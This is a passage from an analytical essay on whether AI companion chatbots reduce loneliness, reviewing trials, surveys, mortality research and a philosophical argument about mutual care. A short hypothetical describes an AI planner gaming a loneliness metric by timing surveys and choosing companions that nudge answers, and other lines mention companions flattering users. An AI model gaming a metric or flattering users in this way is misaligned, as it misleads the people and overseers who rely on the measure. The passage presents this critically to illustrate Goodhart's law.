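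By the same arithmetic, the effect could be larger for heavier users. If Colin would otherwise feel lonely only in the evening, an hour with the chatbot then could remove most of his loneliness. Someone who talked to an AI on and off all day might feel the relief for most of the day. Participants in Fang's trial averaged just over five minutes a day.

Relief from loneliness could also shrink with repeated use. In Kirk's trial, participants' sense that the AI understood them and that they were connected to it fell by 1.7 points a week. If De Freitas and colleagues are right that feeling heard is what eases loneliness, the conversations should have become less effective over the month. The boost to mood from the warmer versions did fade.

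AI use may also change what people want from their relationships. On days 7 and 14, Replika users reported a stronger wish for someone to talk to, for support and for company than people who played word games did, but the difference was gone by day 21. If a conversation provides some company but also makes a person want more, that person could end up about as lonely as before. Li describes the chatbot as a "digital painkiller", something that eases an acute feeling without changing its cause.

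### Whether the comparison groups explain the disagreement

The trials compared AI with very different alternatives, and this accounts for some of their conflicting headlines.

| Trial | AI compared with | Loneliness measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes | A stranger, YouTube, nothing | Straight after | Fell about as much as with a stranger |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | Daily questions only | Before and after each chat | Lower after chats |
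| Li and colleagues, two weeks | A peer, a one-sentence journal | Day after the study | Same as journal, worse than peer |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Word games | Weekly | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Colder versions of the AI | Start and end | No discernible difference |
| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | Other ways of using the AI | Start and end | Small differences |
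| Fréget and colleagues, four weeks | Life as usual | After four weeks | Rose |

Kirk and Fang both compared one kind of AI use with another, so neither trial can show whether using AI is better or worse than not using it. Kirk and colleagues also had a group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, but they didn't assign people to the two groups at random. Guingrich and Graziano compared AI use with word games, which may also help a little socially, since people compare Wordle scores with friends and family. If so, an AI that helped a little could appear to have no effect.

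These differences can't explain everything. De Freitas and Li both compared a chatbot with an unfamiliar human. The chatbot matched the human in De Freitas's 15-minute experiment but not in Li's two-week one. The most likely reason is that a stranger can do little more than a good chatbot in 15 minutes, but over two weeks can remember an exam, ask for advice and suggest a coffee. An especially strong comparison activity doesn't explain why Sam failed to reduce loneliness either, because Sam did no better than writing one sentence a day.

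The French result is harder to interpret because the control group was free to use AI too, which would normally make the groups more alike and hide part of any effect, good or bad. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, specified the comparison with usual behaviour in their trial plan, so they did not choose it afterwards to suit the result. Together, the trials give little reason to expect that handing out AI companions would lower a country's loneliness rate within a month.

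### Assigned conversations and chosen bonds

Colin chose to try a chatbot, liked it and kept going back, while many other people presumably tried one and stopped. A trial that assigns people a chatbot averages the results of both kinds of people. Suppose one participant in 20 found a real confidant and became half a standard deviation less lonely, while the other 19 felt no lasting effect. Average loneliness would fall by only 0.025 SD, well within the range of results that Kirk and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

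Being assigned a companion doesn't rule out a benefit, since Li's students didn't choose their human partners either and still became less lonely. But most participants in these trials had other people in their lives. In Fang's trial, more than half were married or in a relationship, and nearly half had a full-time job. About 72% had never used a companion chatbot. Li's students lived among thousands of potential friends, and her co-author Elizabeth Dunn suggests that AI companions might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults. A widower with no confidants could benefit much more than someone who already has three.

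Taking AI away from people who already use it comes closer to testing a habit they chose. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that two weeks without AI made users less lonely. But trials that assign a few hundred people leave the society around them unchanged, so even this kind can't reproduce a society of people like Colin. Li could pair her students with peers who were willing to text back. In a country where most people took their worries to an AI, fewer might look for a human to talk to, and those who did might find it harder to get an answer.

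The trials also used older AI systems. De Freitas used versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, Li used GPT-4o mini, and Kirk used an open model much smaller than the leading systems of its time. Newer models can hold longer and better-informed conversations, and some can take actions, such as finding a local choir and signing a person up for it. That might reduce loneliness, which sympathetic messages did not do for Li's students.

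A warmer manner seems less likely to help. Sam was already more empathetic than the students' human partners, and in Kirk's trial people became most attached to a moderately warm AI and liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found more relationship-seeking behavior in each year's models. The typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment, and that level brought no discernible gain in social health. The French participants became lonelier even though many of them probably used fairly recent models, since they chose their own tools and the researchers' plan dates from January 2026.

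## What studies of sustained use have found, and how the answer depends on the measure

In most studies, people who already turn to AI for companionship score as lonelier or lower in well-being than people who don't, and Gallup found the same among young people. Unlike the participants in the short trials, these people chose an AI for themselves, and many had used it for months or years. But they may have been lonelier to begin with, and the results also depend on how researchers define loneliness and companionship.

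### Two measures of loneliness over one year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times over 12 months. Half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Participants reported each time how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, such as for companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

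Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use increased also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey, so loneliness and AI use seemed to reinforce each other. These results relied on a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but more chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

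In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn explains that feelings of isolation can shift within months, whereas a sense of social connection is closer to a stable self-image. A woman who believes she has good friends may go on believing it through a lonely winter. If connection scores barely change between surveys, there is little change for chatbot use to predict. But participants who went through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, so the scores can change. If social chatbot use lowers connection at all, its effect over four months is probably smaller than that of a breakup.

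The wording may also matter. As Hedrih describes it, the single question was about feeling emotionally isolated from other people, which encourages the strict reading. Colin could say he had become more isolated from other people this year and still feel no lack. On the broader measure, some participants may have counted a chatbot as a connection, which would hide a loss of human connections. We don't know how participants read either question. Also, a significant result on one measure and a non-significant result on another don't prove that the effects differ, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

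### Frequent use and felt support

The answer can also depend on how researchers measure AI use. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 students in China three times, about eight weeks apart. Hu measured how supported the students felt by chatbots, not how often they used them, and found that those who felt more supported in the second survey were less lonely in the third, after adjusting for their earlier loneliness. A student who uses a chatbot every night but doesn't feel supported by it would count as a heavy user in Folk and Dunn's study and as poorly supported in Hu's, so both findings could be true.

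The loneliness scale, an eight-item version of the UCLA scale, may explain part of this result. Students who feel that a chatbot supports them may disagree that they have no one to turn to, as Colin does on the inclusive reading.

But Hu also found that students who felt more supported by AI became more anxious about social interaction by the next survey, and that greater anxiety predicted more loneliness later. The link between AI support and lower loneliness was significant only among students who had strong support from people at the start, and not among students with little human support, who most resemble people bonded mainly to AI.

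Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of a person's social network and problematic use were better predictors.

### Character.AI users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. They measured well-being by averaging answers to six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. Only one of the six is about loneliness, so a person with a lower score isn't necessarily lonelier.

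About 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Their well-being was lower than other participants' by what appears to be about half a point on a seven-point scale (coefficient −0.48). People with few friends and relatives to confide in were slightly more likely to belong to this group and had much lower well-being. The link between a small network and lower well-being was not detectably weaker among people who used chatbots for companionship, though it should have been if chatbots made up for missing friends.

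Yet more intensive use went with higher well-being overall. Zhang and colleagues found that the well-being gap between companionship users and other users widened as use became more intensive, but the coefficients suggest that the heaviest companionship users were not the unhappiest. The table shows how well-being differed for each additional standard deviation (SD) of intensity or self-disclosure, meaning willingness to tell a chatbot personal things.

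| One SD more of | Mainly for companionship | Mainly for something else |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.01 | +0.30 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.30 | +0.08 |

Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, intensive users had about the same well-being scores as light users. Among everyone else, well-being rose with intensity of use, so the gap between them and the companionship users widened. Part of that rise may reflect the intensity scale, which includes pride in using chatbots. Confident people may express pride more readily, regardless of how chatbots affect them.

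Companionship users who disclosed more about themselves had lower well-being, which does fit the more worrying interpretation. But people may disclose more because something is wrong. In chat histories donated by 237 participants, about 61% of conversations with high self-disclosure involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Colin told his chatbot about a biopsy because he was frightened, and a survey that week would have linked his disclosure with low well-being even if the conversation had helped.

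The results also depend on how companionship is defined. Only 12% chose it as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbots in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Under this wider definition, companionship was still associated with lower well-being (−0.32), but the gap no longer varied significantly with intensity of use or self-disclosure.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use among people with small networks was linked to poor well-being. In the paper's own model, however, the positive link between intensity and well-being was strongest among people with small networks. Their well-being was lower on average, but it was higher among intensive users than among light users.

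### The same kind of user a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey had lower well-being at that point, even after adjustment for their well-being a year earlier. The link was weak, with well-being lower by 0.08 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in intensity. Intensity at the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being at the second.

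The researchers then tested displacement, the idea that time with AI takes the place of time with people. The calculation has three steps:

1. People whose use was one SD more intensive spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person.
2. One SD more time in person went with 0.14 SD higher well-being.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.024 SD lower well-being by way of in-person time.

On the paper's figures, lower in-person contact accounts for less than a third of the link between AI use and lower well-being, though the paper concludes that it is the main explanation. After the researchers took in-person time into account, a link of −0.06 SD remained. That remaining link was no longer statistically significant, but it was more than twice as large as the part that ran through in-person time.

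The data can't show that in-person contact fell, either, because the researchers measured it only at the second survey. A nurse who started working nights might see fewer people and then begin talking to chatbots. Her answers would look the same as those of someone who had stopped seeing friends so they could spend more time with a chatbot.

Drop-out is another problem, because people with higher well-being and people who used chatbots more intensively were less likely to return for the second survey. Contented heavy users like Colin were therefore especially likely to be missing. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured but could not adjust for others. Nearly 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment platform, so many may have dropped out for reasons unrelated to AI.

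Drop-out also makes the simple averages a misleading measure of change over a year of AI use. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 at the first survey and 4.41 at the second, but the second average includes only the people who returned, who had lower well-being to begin with.

### Loneliness in Reddit posts

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, looked for signs of loneliness in what people wrote instead of giving them a questionnaire. They compared 1,984 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep" with three other groups, who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, or no AI at all. They matched the groups on posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress. They used a program trained on posts from a forum for lonely people to estimate how often each person expressed loneliness in the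 year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

Replika users came to express more loneliness relative to all three comparison groups because those groups began to express less, while Replika users' own posts hardly changed. On the study's measure, expressed loneliness rose by 0.03 among Replika users and fell by between 0.30 and 0.47 in the other groups.

Replika may have kept its users from recovering as the comparison groups did, or the comparison groups may have included more people whose troubles were temporary. Two men can sound equally lonely in their posts for a year, one because of a divorce and the other because he has felt that way since school. The divorced man will probably sound better the following year, with or without a chatbot. Matching people on their earlier posts can't fully separate these two cases.

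Posts are also an uncertain substitute for a loneliness score. Someone who writes "I was so lonely before I met her" may be describing relief, but a program that relies on words and short phrases could easily classify the post as lonely. People who join a Replika forum also have a new reason to discuss loneliness.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who first completed the three-item UCLA loneliness scale. Their average answers add up to 6.7, between the two usual thresholds of 6 and 7. Eighteen people recruited from online communities about AI companions can't represent all users, but their scores don't suggest a group free of loneliness.

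### Two weeks without AI

Random assignment removes the problem that lonely people may be more likely to choose AI. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. They paid participants to abstain, blocked 36 AI services in their browsers and checked their ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

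Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also had more in-person contact and slightly more social support. Mood and broader well-being did not differ significantly between the groups, so a government that tracked only happiness would have missed the change.

Most participants did not use ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. In about 8% of the written comments, participants explicitly described turning to people for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues. In 42%, they reported little or no change in their social life.

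Displacement can therefore happen without anyone treating an AI as a friend. If Colin asks a chatbot how to fix a tap, he has no reason to knock on his neighbour's door. He might not miss a conversation about plumbing, but such conversations are one way neighbours get to know each other.

The trial is much weaker evidence about what would happen if Colin lost his closest confidant. All participants had agreed to give up AI in return for $40 a week, which someone deeply attached to a chatbot might refuse to do. They also knew they were abstaining, so they may have expected to feel better or made a special effort to see people. About 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Two weeks after the trial, the groups still differed in loneliness by 0.16 SD among the 442 people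 who answered.

### What each design can rule out

If lonely people are more likely to use AI companions, a single survey can show much more loneliness among users than non-users even when the companions have no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 20% of people are lonely, and that 30% of lonely people and 10% of everyone else use an AI companion. Then 43% of users will be lonely, compared with 16% of non-users.

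| Design | What it helps to rule out | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One survey of existing users | Very little about cause | Lonely people may seek out AI |
| Repeated surveys | That the gap only reflects earlier loneliness | Something else may change both AI use and loneliness; people drop out |
| Matched Reddit users | Differences visible in earlier posts | Hidden differences; posts are not loneliness scores |
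| Random withdrawal of AI | That lonelier people chose to use AI | Expectations; drop-out; short periods; mostly practical use |

Repeated surveys improve on a single one because researchers can compare people who were equally lonely at the start. But a job loss between surveys could still increase both loneliness and chatbot use. Folk and Dunn checked for some such events, including breakups and moving house, but no list could cover every relevant event over four months.

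The studies strongly suggest that lonely people are more likely to seek companionship from AI. The evidence that such use then makes them lonelier is weaker. The trial gives the best evidence that AI can displace contact with people, but that evidence mostly concerns practical use. None of the studies found that people who relied on AI for companionship were generally doing well socially.

### Why a future population could score differently

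If AI companions became common, their users would no longer be an unusually lonely minority. In the same example, if 90% of lonely people and 90% of everyone else used one, 20% of users would be lonely, the same as in the whole population. Users' scores would look much better than they do now, even though the companions still had no effect.

Different norms could also improve the scores. Someone who hides his closest relationship from his family may feel isolated partly because he has to hide it. He would feel less of that isolation if colleagues asked about each other's chatbots as casually as they ask about weekends. People would probably also become more willing to count an AI when answering. As in Colin's case, counting an AI can lower a loneliness score far more than two weeks without AI did.

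Better companions could raise or lower the scores. The Replika and Character.AI studies mostly cover systems from 2023 to early 2026, and newer systems might be better at detecting when a user is withdrawing and encouraging him to call a friend. But the deactivation trial ran between May and July 2026, when people already had much better assistants, and loneliness still fell when they stopped using them. More capable assistants may also give people fewer reasons to ask one another for help.

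Comparing users with non-users could also miss a loss that affects both. Zhang and colleagues point out that when people give their time to AI companions, their friends and relatives lose company too. If Colin stopped making his monthly call to his sister, she would lose that conversation as well, even if she had never used a chatbot. Comparing the two of them might then show no difference in contact.

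## Whether a low loneliness score would still mean what it has meant

People who scored low on loneliness tended to feel better and live longer, and they were somewhat more likely to have others who would help them. But almost all of them had human companions. Whether Colin can expect the same from his low score depends on why low scores went with longer lives.

### What the scores have predicted

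The best-known evidence is *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010), which combined 148 studies of 308,849 people. Participants were 64 on average at the start, and 29% died over an average follow-up of 7.5 years. People with stronger relationships had 1.5 times the odds of surviving. That would be the gap if, for example, 25 of every 100 people with strong relationships died, compared with 33 of every 100 with weak ones.

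The gap depended on what researchers had measured.

| Measure | Odds of survival, better against worse score | Could an AI companion change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of tie and activity combined | 1.91 | Hardly |
| Size of social network | 1.45 | If it counts as a friend |
| Low loneliness | 1.45 | Yes |
| Belief that support is available | 1.35 | Yes, on the inclusive reading |
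| Support actually received | 1.22 (could be chance) | For advice and comfort |
| Living with others | 1.19 (could be chance) | No |

A chatbot could thus hardly change the best predictor, which combined several kinds of tie and activity. The ranking of the predictors is uncertain, because only eight studies measured loneliness and its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.08 to 1.94. The researchers also left out studies in which the support came from a pet or a higher power, so their averages are meant to describe human relationships.

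*Loneliness and Social Isolation as Risk Factors for Mortality* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and colleagues, 2015) found no difference in mortality risk between feeling isolated and being isolated. Loneliness was associated with 26% higher odds of death, isolation with 29% and living alone with 32%, according to the summary in *Loneliness as health risk*, a German review. The associations were stronger in samples with an average age under 65, which is some reason to take them seriously for a man of 46.

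Newer reviews find that loneliness is less strongly linked to death than isolation is. *Loneliness without an epidemic* reports that one review, covering 90 studies and 2.2 million people, found a 14% higher risk of death for loneliness and 32% for isolation. Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone*, found almost the same for older adults, 14% and 35%. The loneliness studies they reviewed varied so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from an 11% lower risk to a 46% higher one. They also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, so the 14% may be too high.

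Yoneda, Jackson and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Is My Loneliness Killing Me?*, after running the same analyses on 11 long-term studies with 175,070 participants. Each additional tenth of the loneliness scale was associated with a 5% higher death rate among equally isolated people, and each additional tenth of the isolation scale with a 3% higher rate among equally lonely people. Adjusting for symptoms of depression changed little.

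The second of those figures is the closest existing evidence about people like Colin. Before anyone had an AI companion, isolated people who were no lonelier than others already died somewhat sooner.

On the eight-item UCLA form, Colin scored 75 out of 100 when he read the questions strictly and 37.5 when he read them inclusively. If the death rate rises 5% for each tenth of the scale, his predicted death rate is about 20% higher on the strict reading than on the inclusive one. He has only one risk of dying, so at least one of these predictions must be wrong.

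### Predicting death and causing it

If feeling lonely damages health, an AI companion that relieves the feeling should protect people. If loneliness is mainly a sign of something else, such as illness, poverty or having nobody to help, a companion could lower the score without lowering the risk. Similarly, grey hair predicts death fairly well, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer. If most people dyed their hair, its colour would also become a poor guide to who was likely to die, and loneliness scores could become less predictive in the same way if many people used companions.

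Illness can make people lonely, for example by keeping them at home. In *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health*, Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues tried to separate cause from consequence with three methods, using data on up to 414,432 people in the United Kingdom. They compared lonely people with similar people who weren't lonely, and then compared siblings, who share much of their upbringing and some of their genes. They also used Mendelian randomisation, which tests whether people whose genes incline them slightly towards loneliness also have worse health. Later illness can't change someone's genes, so this method reduces the risk of mistaking loneliness caused by illness for a cause of illness.

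All three methods suggested that loneliness worsens mental health and makes people more likely to have several illnesses at once. Loneliness showed no consistent effect on any of the specific physical diseases studied, such as stroke or coronary artery disease. Lonely people died sooner in the first two comparisons, but the genetic estimate for death was too imprecise to be informative. Scimex's *Loneliness may not be a direct cause of disease, genetic study suggests* describes an earlier genetic study of 26 diseases that are more common in lonely people. That study found that loneliness was probably not a direct cause of 20 of them.

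Genetic evidence is weaker for loneliness than for something like cholesterol, because a gene that makes people lonelier may do so by making them anxious or ill. Still, the pattern suggests that an AI companion that really relieved loneliness would probably do some good for mental health. No one knows how much of the link between loneliness and survival would carry over to its users.

### Which benefits need a person

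In 2010, Holt-Lunstad and her co-authors described two ways relationships might protect health. Relationships may soften the effect of stressful events by providing comfort, information or practical help. They may also protect health when nothing stressful is happening, because other people encourage healthy habits and give a person roles that make life feel worthwhile.

Comfort is the most likely of these to remain when the support comes from an AI instead of a human. Colin feels that he can talk to someone at any hour, and believing that support was available predicted survival at least as well as receiving it did. This suggests that some of the benefit may come from feeling safe, although seriously ill people also receive more help, which would make received support look less useful than it is. Information should remain too, since a chatbot can explain a hospital letter or remind Colin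 to take his tablets.

Healthy habits are a harder case, because Colin can tell the chatbot that he has given up smoking when he hasn't, but his sister would smell the smoke on his coat.

Some help requires someone to turn up. If Colin fell in his kitchen on a Friday night, his colleagues would probably start to wonder where he was on Monday. After he retired, his sister might be the first to notice, when she made her monthly call. The chatbot could detect that he hadn't typed anything, but it couldn't get help unless someone had given it a way to alert a neighbour or an ambulance. A watch that detects falls would solve part of this problem, and a driverless taxi could take him to hospital. Loans and introductions are more difficult, because a chatbot has no savings or circle of friends. A friend can lend Colin money on trust and bring him to a dinner where he meets four other people.

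Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) come closest to testing how much physical presence matters. They followed about 30,000 people aged 50 and over in Guangzhou, China, for an average of 13 years. People who never saw friends or relatives from outside their household had a death rate 60% higher than those who saw them at least monthly. For people with no contact by telephone or letter, the death rate was 27% higher. Conversation at a distance may therefore have some benefit by itself. But only 160 people were in the group that never saw anyone, so the difference between the two figures is uncertain. A friend who telephones can also visit in person.

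A device can also help people reconnect with each other. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes Richard, a man in his sixties who lived alone and received an Amazon Echo, a voice assistant, as part of a small study. He used it to video-call his niece, whom he hadn't seen for a long time, while she was driving a combine harvester. Participants' loneliness fell slightly over three months, and it fell more among those whose device had a screen. If Richard's loneliness score were low because of calls like this, it would mean something much closer to what low scores used to mean than if it were low because he joked with the Echo.

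### Heart rates, and the missing evidence

If AI company protects health by reducing stress, the reduction should be measurable in the body. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials with adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced reported stress by 0.41 standard deviations across six studies. There is less physical evidence, and the results are mixed.

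Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 297 people to talk to a human, talk to a chatbot or do neither. Talking to a human reduced loneliness more. Heart rate variability, the small changes in the time between beats, fell in both groups that talked, which the researchers interpret as a sign that being socially active is physically demanding. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) found that older people's heart rates tended to be lower and steadier with a robot than with a person, though the difference could easily be chance. Those researchers took the steadier heartbeat as a sign of calm. The two teams gave nearly opposite meanings to a similar change, so even a clear result might not tell us whether AI company is restful or just less engaging.

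*Physiological Responses to Virtual Reality‐Based Stress Regulation and Relaxation Interventions* summarises an older experiment with 56 students that tested support before a stressful task. After the task, students supported by a computer-controlled figure in virtual reality had higher heart rates than those supported by a person in the room. The figure gave pre-programmed answers for five minutes, which is much more limited than what Colin has now.

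*MEM-STRESS* (2026) followed people through daily life with a sensor ring and a stress-management chatbot. Among 30 users, heart rate was lower during conversations than before and after them, but the researchers don't attribute this to the chatbot, because people generally sit down to type and sitting can itself lower heart rate.

No study has run long enough to compare with the mortality research. These experiments lasted minutes or weeks and mostly tested people who were new to the AI, rather than people who had confided in it for years. Nobody has yet published rates of death, hospital admission or dementia for people whose closest confidant is an AI. There has hardly been time to do so, since few people had such a bond before 2023 and the studies in the 2010 review ran for more than seven years on average.

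### Loneliness as a signal

An AI companion that relieves loneliness without replacing human help could do harm if loneliness is what makes people seek that help. John Cacioppo, the neuroscientist who pioneered research on loneliness, described it as a biological signal like hunger, thirst or pain. For most of human history, a person cut off from others was in danger, so a feeling that drove people back to company helped them survive and have children.

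In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, the psychologist Bloom (2025) thinks loneliness pushes people to text a friend or turn up for brunch, and also to ask what they are doing that drives others away. A companion that removed the discomfort would remove the reason to ask. It might also flatter its user. A teenager whose companion acts fascinated by everything he says may never learn to notice when he is boring someone.

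Suppose Colin quarrels with his sister about their mother's house. In the past he might have felt wretched for three days and then rung her. Now a chatbot consoles him by bedtime and he doesn't ring, yet his loneliness score that month is very low.

The comparison with hunger has limits, though, because hunger usually means that a person needs food, while loneliness is a poor guide to whether someone lacks contact. Bennett reports a British study of about 4,500 people who were lonely or isolated. Only around 9% were both, and most were lonely without any obvious shortage of company. They may have been unhappy with the quality of their relationships, or they may have felt lonely when nothing was missing. It is also unclear whether AI stops people from feeling a need for company. In the first two weeks of the three-week trial, Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did.

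Some people can't act on the signal at all. A housebound widow who has outlived her friends gains nothing from an urge to go out and see friends. Bloom accepts this, and calls it humane to offer AI company to people for whom loneliness is needless suffering, especially the elderly or cognitively impaired. He also co-wrote an earlier paper praising empathic AI.

Lasting loneliness can also make people withdraw. Yoneda and colleagues describe how lonely people become watchful for rejection, expect encounters to go badly and keep their distance, which leaves them lonelier. More discomfort won't help someone caught in this loop. An AI companion that calmed them might make it easier to accept an invitation to lunch, or equally to stay at home.

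Bloom's exception could apply to very many people in a population bonded mainly to AI companions. If few people were still looking for human company, Colin could do little more about a lonely evening than the widow can, and the companions would be part of the reason.

### Rewarding a lower score

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are rewarded for improving it. A school judged only on exam results will focus its teaching on the exam, which makes the results a worse measure of what pupils know.

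Imagine a city of a million adults whose loneliness agency has £10 million a year. An AI planner spends the money, and its only goal is to lower the average loneliness score. It has two options:

| | AI companions | Clubs, sport and volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | £50 | £500 |
| People reached | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Fall in each person's score | 3 points | 6 points |
| Fall in the city's average | 0.6 points | 0.12 points |

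The planner buys companions because they lower the average five times as much, even though the clubs do twice as much for each person who joins. The clubs might also leave 20,000 people with someone to drive them to hospital, but nobody asked the planner to count that. Real programmes look more like the second column. In *Nearly 10% of Europeans say they have no close friends*, Pereira and Yilmaz say Finland's youth policy includes sport, community service and help with finding jobs. These all take time to lead to friendships.

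The numbers are invented, and the 3-point fall may be too large, since a month of personal conversations with AI made people lonelier in the large French trial. But a planner that aimed only to lower the score would keep looking for ways to do so, including ways that don't require anyone to lie. It could send out the questionnaire just after people's evening chat, when De Freitas found loneliness about 6 points lower. It could also choose companions that call themselves "someone who's always here for you", so that more users would adopt the inclusive reading.

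Adding a second target, such as meetings with friends, would help a little until the planner learned that it could reach the target with five-minute meetings. It would be better for another organization to check a random sample of residents on things the planner isn't rewarded for, including whether they have a person who would come if they were ill.

### How to find out

To test whether a low score still predicts what it used to, researchers could add a few questions to long-term studies like those Yoneda and colleagues analysed. Those studies already record loneliness, isolation, health and deaths. Participants would also report whether their closest confidant is a human or an AI, and how many people they could call on for help.

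The key comparison is between three groups with equally low loneliness scores: people with a human confidant, people with an AI confidant, and contented hermits with no confidant. If the AI group lived as long as the group with human confidants, a low score would still mean what it has meant, at least for survival. If the AI group died at the same rate as the hermits, their companions would have made them content without reducing their risk of death.

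Researchers should also check whether higher scores still signal the same increase in risk. They could estimate

log death rate = baseline + *b*₁*L* + *b*₂*A* + *b*₃*LA*,

where *L* is loneliness from 0 to 10 and *A* is 1 for people with an AI confidant and 0 for people with a human one. A positive *b*₂ would mean that, at the lowest loneliness score, people with an AI confidant died sooner than people with a human one. If *b*₃ differed from zero, an extra point of loneliness would carry a different risk in the two groups.

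Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% higher in the AI group, researchers would need about 2,600 deaths if a tenth of participants had an AI confidant, and about 24,000 if one in a hundred did. Yoneda's 11 studies recorded 32,239 deaths, so a study of this size is feasible, but only once such bonds are fairly common among older people.

People who turn to AI may also be sicker or lonelier to begin with. Studies that had followed them for years before they did so could adjust for that, and comparing siblings would also help. A trial could do more by offering AI companions to a random half of a group of isolated older people, then tracking everyone's blood pressure and hospital admissions for two or three years. It would probably be too small to detect a difference in deaths, and it would test companions that people were given rather than ones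 they had chosen.

Researchers could get some answers sooner by recording how long participants who fell or had a stroke waited before someone found them, and who found them. If people with AI confidants waited longer than equally contented people with human ones, health services could no longer treat a low loneliness score as a sign that someone would notice an emergency. They could start by giving people with AI confidants an alarm.

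## Reciprocity: whether a bond in which only one side can care should count, and whether a measure could tell

An alarm could bring help to Colin if he fell, but it wouldn't give him anyone to help. Most questions about social support are about what a person receives, and a chatbot can supply a good deal of that. A critic could accept all of Colin's good scores, suppose that he lives to 90, and still object that care flows only one way in his closest relationship, if it flows at all. The argument can be set out in steps:

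1. A good social life includes mutual care, meaning at least one close relationship in which each party cares about the other for the other's own sake.
2. An AI companion does not care about its user.
3. An AI companion has no good of its own, so its user cannot care about it for its own sake.
4. A bond with an AI companion is therefore not a relationship of mutual care.
5. Most members of the AI-bonded population have no relationship of mutual care with a human being either.
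6. Most of them therefore lack part of a good social life, whatever they report.

Step 5 doesn't follow from the description of the population. Colin's closest confidant is a chatbot, but his sister would drive him to hospital, and he would presumably do the same for her. If that counts as mutual care, the argument applies only to people with weaker human ties than his. It would still apply to Colin if a good social life requires mutual care between a person and their closest confidant.

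### Being a friend to a chatbot

People who doubt that a chatbot can be a friend usually say that it doesn't care about its users. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, agree, but they base their case on the argument that you can't be friends with an AI because you can't be a friend to it.

Friends want each other to do well for the other's own sake. A vet who treats animals only for the money may treat them excellently, but he doesn't care about them in this way. According to Lott and Hasselberger, it makes sense to care about something for its own sake only if it has a good of its own. In their example, fresh oil is good for a car and sand in the fuel line is bad for it, but only because people want the car to run. A camel does have a good of its own, since cacti are good for it whatever people want camels for. They argue that a chatbot, like the car, has no good of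 its own.

Colin might reply that he is fond of the character he talks to, not the software. Lott and Hasselberger answer that companies design the character for human purposes too. They imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise responding with compassion. If a virus made Lamentbot cheerful, the program would no longer serve its purpose, but nobody would have escaped from misery.

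On their account, Colin misses the pleasure of seeing a friend's life go well and of having helped. He also doesn't practice the patience, forgiveness and self-sacrifice that a friend's needs require. They accept that AI companions may benefit some people, but think a tool for friendship is a contradiction, because anything that could be a friend would be more than a tool.

The weakest part of this argument is its emphasis on purpose. If parents had a second child partly to provide bone marrow for the first, the second child would still have a good of her own. Lott and Hasselberger make a similar allowance for dogs bred as companions, since dogs are living beings. Having a good of one's own therefore seems to depend on being alive, or on being able to fare well or badly in one's own right, rather than on not having been made for a purpose. They admit that their account of what has a good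 of its own is incomplete, and they limit their conclusion to existing systems.

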